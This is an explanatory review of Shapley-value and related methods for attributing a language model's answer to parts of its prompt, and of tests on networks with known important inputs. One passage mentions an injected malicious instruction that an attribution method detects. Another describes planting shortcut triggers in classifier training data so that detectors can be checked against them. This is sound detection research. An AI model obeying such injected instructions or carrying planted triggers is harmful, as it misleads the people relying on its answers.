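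Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2024) used inflation rates of 50 percent for energy and 6 percent for other goods in their November 2024 slides, *Expectation formation in Large Language Models*. The 88 percent in the later prompts is for household energy only. The official rate for all energy, including motor fuels, was 48.3 percent. The prompt's wording, "energy price inflation", could mean either rate.

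### Newer models

The model is now more than three years old, and its successors behave differently. Anesti and colleagues gave the prompts, without the price information, to a series of OpenAI models, using 200 personas and nine orderings of the answer options. The average answer was about 3 points higher for each year later that a model was released. Later releases gave higher answers even among some models with the same official cut-off of September 2021. The researchers suspect that these models picked up information about the surge from later training on human feedback.

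They also tried six open-weight models that had no such information and had at most 30 billion parameters. These models often chose several options, made up new ones or repeated the question, so the decomposition uses only one model.

Nobody appears to have published the same decomposition for a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 newer language models with boosted trees trained separately for each task. The 32 tasks came from six US household surveys and included questions about expected inflation. The trees had the best average rank, 3.4, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 3.8.

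Huang and colleagues found that newer models overreact in some settings, though they did not break down the answers by input. One question was what share of a permanent 10 percent rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5 percent, while Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models predicted between 30 and 40 percent. This suggests that newer models can still respond too strongly to information in a prompt, but it doesn't show that these models give too much weight to food prices.

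Repeating the decomposition with 200 personas would take only 1,600 prompts, or a few times that to vary the order of the price information. The harder problem is that a current model's training data covers 2022 and 2023. If a prompt gives energy inflation as 88 percent, the model may link that figure to the UK's energy crisis and reproduce the official inflation rate from its training data. The Shapley value would correctly credit the energy figure with changing the answer, but an economist could mistake this memorized response for the weight the model gives to energy prices. Huang and colleagues held out survey data released after 16 February 2026, which is later than the training data of most of their models. Using price information from a similarly recent survey would prevent a model from reproducing a memorized answer, and researchers could still set the three inflation rates as high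 as they liked.

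## Attributing a language model's answer to the parts of its prompt

The three inflation rates in the Bank of England researchers' prompt were easy to treat as separate features because each could be set to zero without changing the rest of the text. Most prompts don't divide so clearly. A bank's credit assistant might read a letter, a payment history and several emails before recommending a refusal. To find out which of them mattered, an auditor has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove one and how to measure the change in the answer. A language model's answers can also vary randomly when the prompt stays the same, so the auditor needs a way to tell the effect of a deletion from chance.

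### Dividing up the prompt

The features can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), whole words, sentences or documents. For agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats each tool as a feature. For models that answer questions about videos, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) uses single words and whole video frames as features.

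Dividing a prompt into smaller parts locates an influence more precisely, but each added part doubles the number of coalitions. A prompt with 20 sentences has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values at one second per run would take about 12 days. If the same text has 200 words and each word is a feature, there are about $10^{60}$ coalitions. Even when each feature is a whole document, exact values are feasible only for a small number of documents, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. Documents that a search system retrieves for the same question also tend to overlap, which causes a problem described below.

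Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *ContextCite* that their method predicted the effects of deleting words less well than the effects of deleting sentences. They suggest this may be because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### Removing a part

In a GDP model, the baseline for a missing indicator comes from background data. Text has no average value, so to leave out part of a prompt, researchers delete it, blank it out, or replace it with a mask symbol or a neutral phrase. A mask symbol suits models that learned to fill in masked words during training, but most chat models did not learn that way.

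Deleting part of a prompt can change the meaning of the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that describes John, then Charlie, and then begins a sentence with "He". If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "He" refers to John. The model's answer may then change because the text now makes a false statement about John, not because the answer depended on the information about Charlie. Interventional Shapley values have a similar problem when indicators are correlated, because they produce unrealistic inputs.

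Replacing part of the prompt with a neutral phrase keeps the text grammatical, but someone has to write that phrase, and the attribution then measures the effect of using the original phrase instead of that particular substitute.

### Turning an answer into a number

Shapley values divide a number among the parts of the prompt, so the auditor has to express the model's answer as a number. This is easy for a yes/no decision, where the number can be the probability of "yes". For multiple-choice questions, Pollard and Wray use the model's raw score for each answer's letter.

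For longer answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculate the probability that the model would repeat its original answer word for word when given the shortened prompt. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. The method can also score one sentence of the answer while keeping the earlier ones fixed, but it can then miss a source. Suppose the answer gives someone's year of birth and then, in the next sentence, their age. The age follows from the year of birth, so its probability may not change when the auditor deletes the source for that year.

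An auditor who can see only the text can compare answers by similarity. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a measure that counts shared words and gives rarer words more weight. This measure can miss a reversed decision. With equal weights, "the loan should be approved" and "the loan should not be approved" have a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, while "Yes, lend them money" has a similarity of zero to the first sentence, although it recommends the same thing. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings handle paraphrases better but can still give too little weight to a "not". If the audit is about a decision, it is safer to score the decision itself.

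### Random outputs and the Shapley properties

At temperatures above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues compared four ways of calculating an attribution to work out which Shapley properties still hold despite this variation. The first two use the full Shapley formula, but one runs the model again each time a coalition appears in the formula, while the other runs each coalition once and reuses the result. The third calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring parts, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and moves the window along one part at a time. The fourth is leave-one-out, which deletes one part at a time from the full prompt.

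| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Runs for 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new run each time | No | Yes | Yes | 20,971,520 |
| Shapley, results reused | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,048,576 |
| Sliding window of three parts | No | No | Yes | 144 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 21 |

Efficiency fails when each term uses a new run of the model, because terms that should cancel do not. With two parts, A and B, half of $v(\{A\})$ is added to A's value and half is subtracted from B's. If the model answers "yes" (1) on the first run for $v(\{A\})$ and "no" (0) on the second, the sum of the attributions is off by 0.5.

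The sliding window breaks two properties even when outputs are not random. Naudot and colleagues show this with a game of four parts whose total is 2. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to that total, but the ones they print add up to 1.25, and the ones their algorithm gives add up to 3.25.

Symmetry and dummy hold only in a weak sense. The dummy property guarantees a part a value of zero if the recorded outputs are the same with and without it. Random outputs are seldom the same, so an irrelevant sentence will usually get some credit or blame by chance. Reusing results makes the attributions add up but doesn't prevent this. The attributions then explain one particular set of random draws, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is.

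An auditor can reduce the problem by running each coalition several times, storing the average score and using it throughout the formula. The attributions then add up exactly and the noise shrinks, but ten runs per coalition take ten times as much compute as one.

Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. They gave it lists of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease and treated each symptom as a feature. As the number of symptoms changed, the version that reused results agreed most consistently with Shapley values computed from new runs. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and the method that used a window of three symptoms fell in between.

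### Sampling coalitions

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's method, TokenSHAP, samples coalitions instead of running all of them. It records the answer to the full prompt, then deletes each token in turn and tries a random selection of other coalitions. It measures how similar each new answer is to the original. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

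They call this score a Shapley value, but if the method ran every coalition, it would produce a Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. The two agree when there are only two parts. If an answer changes by 1 only when three sentences are all present, each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values then add up to 0.75 rather than 1, so they don't satisfy efficiency.

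With few random coalitions, TokenSHAP is close to leave-one-out, and if it uses only the single deletions, it ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra coalitions made the scores more accurate once the sample reached about 40 percent of all coalitions. For 20 tokens, that is about 419,000 model runs.

The main test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by the language model Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should have no gap on average, so 0.017 suggests that the test was noisy, and TokenSHAP's lead is modest compared with that noise.

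Sampling can approximate Shapley values with much less computation than calculating them exactly. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used sampling for 20 features, the actions of four simulated agents over five steps. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values was typically above 0.99. Sentences in a prompt may interact in more complicated ways than those actions.

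### Fitting a sparse linear model

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that most sentences in a long prompt have little effect on any one statement in the answer. It works as follows:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability $p$ of the original answer given the shortened prompt, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit.
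3. Repeat this for a few dozen random deletions.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. The coefficients are the attributions.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression with 98 coefficients would need at least 98 runs, but the lasso can use fewer because it sets most coefficients to zero. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

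The researchers tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, using the small open-weight models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that use the model's internals. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 percent of the time.

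These results show that ContextCite finds influential sentences, but not that it estimates Shapley values. If its regression were fitted on every coalition without a lasso penalty, the coefficients would be Banzhaf values of the converted probability. ContextCite still takes 32 times as much compute as producing the answer, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that each new example needs its own regression.

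### Groups of words that matter together

A linear model gives each part a single number, which can misrepresent words that change each other's meaning. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model gives the sentence a positive score of 0.9, but 0.1 if either "never" or "fails" is missing, and 0.5 if both are. Each word then has a Shapley value of

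$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.1-0.5)+(0.9-0.1)\bigr] = 0.2.$$

Both words look mildly positive, although each lowers the score by 0.4 on its own. The interaction between them is $0.9-0.1-0.1+0.5 = 1.2$.

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, looks for such groups. It writes the model's score for any coalition $S$ as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of parts and the Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the group matters. In the example, the coefficient is −0.1 for each word and 0.3 for the pair. A long text has far too many groups to check, but nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. SPEX chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each important group leaves a recognizable pattern in the scores, so SPEX can identify it without trying every group.

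SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, but it needs around 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 parts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold using gradient boosting, the method that economists use for nowcasting. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too, and boosted trees are good at learning this structure. ProxySPEX runs the model on prompts with parts randomly deleted and trains the trees to predict the model's score from which parts remain. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In two tests, about 200 coefficients were enough. Simple formulas convert them into Shapley or Banzhaf values.

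The boosted trees stand in for the language model, so the explanation can only be as good as their predictions. Butler and colleagues checked those predictions on 1,000 new deletions per example, using film reviews, two sets of questions and captioned images. ProxySPEX predicted the scores about 15 to 25 percent better than a lasso. It did less well in simulations where large groups mattered but the smaller groups within them did not. ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but fitting the trees takes time, so the whole calculation was only about three to five times faster.

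On the same kind of test, Shapley values did worse than always predicting the average score. This doesn't mean they were wrong, because the test favours the lasso. It deletes about half the parts at random, and the lasso is fitted to exactly such deletions, while Shapley values give equal weight to all coalition sizes. In the loan example, setting features to their averages favoured interventional values in the same way.

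Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They told the model that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the classic puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. That is plausible, but SPEX shows only which words mattered together. Restating the same situation without the familiar words would test the explanation more directly.

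Interactions are also hard to interpret. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important group of three that SPEX found was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that such annotations are plain lists, which can't confirm how the parts combine. They also record what a reader needs to answer the question, so they can't establish what the model used.

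### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose a loan file mentions a missed payment in a letter and again in a summary. A model recommends refusal with a probability of 0.9 if its prompt includes at least one of these sentences and 0.1 if it includes neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although the missed payment raised the probability by 0.8.

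The Shapley value also considers coalitions in which the other sentence is missing. Whichever sentence comes first adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. The attributions add up to 0.8, but the share of each sentence shrinks as the file repeats the fact:

| Sentences stating the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
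| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

With eight copies, a minor detail worth 0.15 would rank above every mention of the missed payment. The Banzhaf value falls faster because a copy makes a difference only if all the others are missing, which is rare in random deletions. ContextCite has a similar weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect its linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and recommend checking the model's predictions on a few deletions not used to fit it.

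Two Shapley values of 0.4 also don't show that the sentences are interchangeable. If the model recommended refusal only when the prompt contained both, each would still get 0.4. Each sentence's leave-one-out value would then be 0.8 instead of zero, and the interaction would be +0.8 instead of −0.8. An auditor who wants to know whether removing one sentence would have changed the decision should also look at leave-one-out or the interaction.

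Leave-one-out can go wrong even without exact copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports sampled Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 for three cooperating agents, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0, missing the first agent's contribution.

Tests of attribution methods may understate the problem of repetition. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators masked each element of a page and discarded ambiguous cases. They kept 78 of the 115 questions (68 percent) whose answer appeared only once, but only 11 of the 30 (37 percent) whose answer had a copy elsewhere. A method can therefore do well on the benchmark without handling repetition.

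One remedy is to treat all sentences that state the same fact as a single feature, which would get the full 0.8 in the example, but the auditor has to find those sentences first. *MaxShapley* (2025) instead has a language model rate how well each source supports each key point of an answer, and gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. Its scoring rule doesn't require rerunning the model with sources missing, so exact Shapley values take little compute, but they measure which sources support the answer rather than which ones led the model to give it.

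### A favourable case in financial text

Shapley values work well for text when there are few parts, natural replacements and a numerical score. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give several examples of this kind. In one, a language model called BART-Large-MNLI assigns a company to an industry on the basis of the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace". The features are "AI" and "lending", and there are only four versions of the sentence:

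| Words included | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For technology, the Shapley value of "AI" is $\tfrac12[(0.82-0.24)+(0.56-0.05)]$, or about 0.55, and that of "lending" is about −0.22. For finance, the two values are −0.31 and 0.48. All four versions are grammatical, and anyone can run them and check the arithmetic.

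Chen and Guo also prove that the attributions are consistent with certain kinds of financial knowledge when the model's scores are. For example, if replacing a neutral phrase with "strong" never lowers the model's score in any sentence, then "strong" can't get a negative attribution. If the model handles a word incorrectly, the attribution should reflect that error, even if the result contradicts financial knowledge.

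One example is a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. The model gave it a 64 percent probability of technology and only 14 percent of finance. The attribution traces this error to the phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning", which added 0.50 to the probability of technology and subtracted 0.20 from that of finance. "Quantitative investment management" and "trading strategies" added only 0.11 and 0.06 to the probability of finance.

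These models score short texts rather than write answers. An auditor of a chat model would have to choose a score and deal with random outputs to get an equally clear table.

### Steps in an agent's instructions

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to agents that follow written instructions, known as skills. They divided a skill for writing job-offer letters into 10 steps, one for scheduling a factory into 9 and one for parsing dialogues into 11. They ran the agent with every combination of each skill's steps, which made 1,024, 512 and 2,048 versions respectively. They scored each version by the share of three test tasks that the agent completed.

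With three tasks, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Leave-one-out compares only two of these scores for each step, so many steps tied. Shapley values average many comparisons, so they separated the steps better. In the scheduling skill, one of the valuable steps was code for deciding when to try a different machine, which had a value of 0.116. In the letter-writing skill, a background remark about why Word splits up text had a value of −0.019.

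As a check, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked steps and found that success fell fastest when they used the Shapley ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they measured success as the average over all versions without the removed steps, using the same runs they had used to calculate the Shapley values. When only one step has been removed, this average is lowest if that step has the highest Banzhaf value, so the test favours methods that average over many versions. A test on new tasks would be fairer.

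For longer skills, they estimated Shapley values from a limited number of versions, choosing versions where the effect of a step still seemed uncertain. The limit was three times the square of the number of steps, so a ten-step skill used at most 300 versions instead of 1,024. The estimates were closer to the exact values than those from the other sampling methods they tried.

Liu and colleagues warn that when later steps in a workflow depend on earlier ones, a large Shapley value may show only that a step is structurally necessary, not that it contains good advice. For example, if every later step needs a file that step three creates, removing step three makes the whole task fail.

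### What prompt attribution leaves out

The baseline includes whatever the model would have answered from knowledge stored in its weights, so no part of the prompt gets credit for it. If a model learned during training that a company went bankrupt, deleting the sentence that reports the bankruptcy may not change the model's answer. The sentence then correctly gets little credit, but the attribution doesn't show where the information came from.

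The attributions also depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. Two models that give the same answers for every coalition have the same Shapley values, even if one works out the answer and the other has memorized it. Butler and colleagues describe their method as finding which combinations of inputs matter, and leave it to research on a model's internal workings to explain how the model uses them.

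Attribution is also harder for models that write out their reasoning before answering. If the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the answer may not change, because the reasoning repeats the sentence's content. Having the model reason again for each coalition avoids this, but makes every run slower and more expensive and adds random variation to the answers. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as features, which would show how much each step contributed to the answer but not which part of the prompt led to that step.

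## Tests on networks whose important inputs are known

An auditor who attributes a language model's answer to parts of its prompt usually can't check the attribution, because nobody knows which parts the model relied on. Researchers have built artificial cases where this is known. Some design inputs with parts that they can remove cleanly, then measure how a network's output changes. Others plant a shortcut in the training data that the network has to use to score well. Both approaches establish which inputs the model uses, not which inputs are actually related to the target. Much of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and uses small image and text classifiers, but a comparison of nine attribution methods came out in September 2026.

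### Why the usual checks are weak

When the important inputs aren't known, researchers usually mask the inputs that an attribution ranks highly and measure how the output changes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) shows that useless attributions can pass such tests. One common measure, Average Drop, keeps only the highlighted part of an image and records how far the model's confidence falls. An attribution that highlights every pixel gets a perfect score because the whole image is kept. A combined measure that also penalizes large highlighted areas gave a good score to an attribution that assigned 0.5 to every pixel except two.

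To find out which measures of attribution quality work, researchers pasted geometric shapes onto pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every type of shape appeared on the same backgrounds, so only the shape could predict the class. The networks classified about 99 percent of the test images correctly. Of the measures tested, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with how closely the attributions matched the shapes.

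Sarpong and Commey describe another weak test, which checks only whether the attributions add up to the right total. Shapley values always do, even if the credit goes to the wrong features.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a neutral body with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, and each species has its own combination of these parts. The researchers can redraw the same bird without its beak, showing the background that the beak had covered.

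A network that has seen only complete birds might react unpredictably to one without a beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five parts at random from half the training images. For an incomplete bird, they counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. The ground truth for each part is how much the network's score for the bird's species falls when that part is removed.

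Hesse and colleagues ranked the five parts by this measure and compared the ranking with those from the attribution methods. On their scale, 1 means the same order, 0.5 no relationship and 0 the reverse order. Integrated gradients scored between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the network. RISE, which hides random areas of an image and averages the outputs, had the best result, 0.79. They concluded that all the methods were weak at ranking the parts, though better at identifying which parts mattered at all.

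Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately. If either the tail or the wings are enough to identify a species, both may look unimportant, as repeated sentences do in leave-one-out. Zhou, Booth and colleagues had already criticized deletion tests for this reason in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021).

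### Nine methods, three kinds of data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to three other kinds of data:

- Silhouettes. They turned the birds into black-and-white shapes and dropped three species that had differed from others only in colour.
- Outlines. They traced each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gives a time series of up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again.
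- A table with three features. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a case is positive if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

They trained one model on each. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, the models reached 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for outlines and 0.98 for the table. The test concerns the model's responses, not its accuracy, so the low score for outlines does not invalidate it.

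The tests used a similarity score to compare each attribution with the ground truth. Both sets of importances are scaled to add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the smaller of the two values for each component, so an attribution identical to the ground truth scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
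| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, window version | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, region version | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient method uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. DeepLIFT traces the output's difference from a baseline back through the network. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs, as KernelSHAP does, but with different weights. T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE learns simple rules from examples similar to the one being explained.

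The ranking for silhouettes means little because the leading scores are close together and their standard deviations are about 0.43, which suggests many images scored near 0 and others near 1. A second measure, of whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, gave almost the opposite order. LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. But LIME and KernelSHAP had an advantage, because a program divided each image into regions and so separated the bird from the background.

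KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 for outlines is probably due more to how the researchers divided the input than to Shapley values. They treated each point as a separate feature, and moving one point out of a thousand hardly changes a bird's outline. Grouping points into windows a tenth of the series long, as T-SHAP does, raised the score to 0.424. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also suspect that their small set of background data hurt KernelSHAP's performance.

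### How much of the error is a difference in definition

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of limitations in the attribution methods. For the table, however, the ground truth is the change in output when one feature falls by a single step of 0.01. This is almost the same as the slope, so the gradient method was bound to do well. KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME all compared the input with a baseline of zero and scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

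Take a case where the first feature is 1 and the other two are 0.7. The weighted sum is 0.83, so the case is positive. If the network has learned the formula, three reasonable measures of importance give very different answers:

| Measure, scaled to add up to 1 | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower each feature by 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Set each feature to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
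| Shapley value with a baseline of zero | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The sine curve is almost flat near 1, so lowering the first feature slightly has hardly any effect. Setting it to zero brings the sum down to 0.33 and makes the case negative. The case stays positive if only one of the other two features is set to zero. The Shapley value still gives those two some credit because the first feature can't reach the threshold alone.

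In this case, an exact Shapley value would score only 0.36 against the researchers' ground truth. It would score 0.67 against the effect of removing each feature completely, and the remaining gap comes entirely from interaction between features.

Most of KernelSHAP's apparent error in the table probably comes from the difference in definition. Sampling error should be small, because three features have only eight coalitions. A rough calculation of the definition's effect ignores the threshold, so the features don't interact. A Shapley value with a baseline of zero is then proportional to $w_i\sin(\pi x_i/2)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, and the effect of a small step is proportional to $w_i\cos(\pi x_i/2)$. Across the 27 cases in which each feature is 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, the average similarity between the two is 0.70, so an exact Shapley value would fall 0.30 short of a perfect score.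 KernelSHAP falls 0.40 short. The real network has a threshold, so this calculation is only a guide.

The silhouette test removes whole parts, so step size is not an issue. However, it gives every pixel in a part the same importance, which penalizes a method that correctly identifies the beak but highlights only its edge. The parts can also interact, and researchers could measure the effect by drawing all 32 combinations of a bird's five parts, calculating exact Shapley values and scoring them against the same ground truth. No Shapley method could be expected to beat that score.

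### Shortcuts planted in text

In the second type of test, the researchers know which inputs matter because they planted them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up tokens to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another one was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

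The researchers trained two kinds of text classifier, BERT (a language model from 2018) and the older LSTM. To confirm that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on examples where only the planted tokens could predict the label. The classifiers labeled at least 99.7 percent of these examples correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50 percent right.

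The next table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. A method had to find one token for the single-token shortcut and two for the others.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
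| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Using the size of the gradient worked almost perfectly for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked better for the LSTM than for BERT. A good result on one type of network is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, and a method that finds single-token shortcuts may miss two-token ones.

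Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. With a mask symbol as the baseline, integrated gradients found 71 percent of the tokens for the ordered pair in BERT, compared with 31 percent with a baseline of zero and 14 percent with the padding symbol. Averaging the gradient's components instead of using its overall size reduced the score for single tokens in BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.

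Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. LIME, the method they tested that is most similar to SHAP, did fairly well on both networks. The test also measures only how a method ranks tokens, so a method could get a perfect score while greatly overstating or understating how much a token mattered.

### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues also give an example of four methods explaining the same BERT prediction. One method gave the word "eastwood" in a film review the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names would not know which method to believe.

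Some of these methods may not contradict each other. The method that ranked "eastwood" highest measures only the size of an effect, while the two that ranked it lowest also measure its direction. A word that strongly lowers the score for the predicted label would produce this pattern, and all three methods would then be right. Before treating a disagreement as an error, an auditor should check whether the methods measure the same thing, as with the small steps and zero baselines above. Two methods can also agree because they share a misleading baseline, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

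### Forcing a network to use the shortcut

A network can ignore a planted watermark if the rest of the image already predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues prevented this by first assigning the labels at random. They then blurred, brightened, recoloured or watermarked the positive images, or added noise to them, so that only the alteration could predict the label.

Researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar-looking bird species, and 70 of them were more than 95 percent accurate. In those 70, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region of each image. SHAP did best of five methods, but it placed only 69 percent there on average. Random attribution would have placed 40 percent there, because the region covered 40 percent of the image. SHAP found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network relied on its absence.

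The requirement of nearly 100 percent is somewhat strict. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines the predicted class, but other pixels can still change the score slightly. Zhou and colleagues added up absolute attributions, so thousands of tiny effects that cancel out in the score still lower the method's result. This could explain part of SHAP's shortfall, but not why it did much better with some alterations than with others.

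They also tested attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word when it combines them. People sometimes read these weights as explanations. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97 percent accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and got only 8.6 percent of the attention.

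### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user didn't suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For each kind of image, they trained some networks that relied on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others that relied on none of these.

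They checked this by adding the cue to images that didn't have it. This switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time in the networks they classed as defective, and less than 10 percent of the time in the normal networks.

The attributions often highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the integrated gradients attribution and the tag's location was 0.67 in defective networks and 0.46 in normal ones. For dogs, it was 0.79 and 0.77, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from seeing the tag highlighted. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

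For images without the tag, the researchers compared the attributions from defective and normal networks. With integrated gradients, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the attributions differed. But an auditor usually has only one network to examine, and two normal networks might also differ this much.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants had no warning about possible cues, the median rating for defective classifiers was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. Participants who saw explanations were less confident but did not reject the classifiers. When participants were warned, the median fell to 2 with explanations that measure a network's reliance on concepts the user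 names, but stayed at 3 with the attribution method.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues. But attributions still work best when an auditor already suspects a particular cue, and the auditor can then test that cue without an attribution, by adding or removing it and checking whether the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks.

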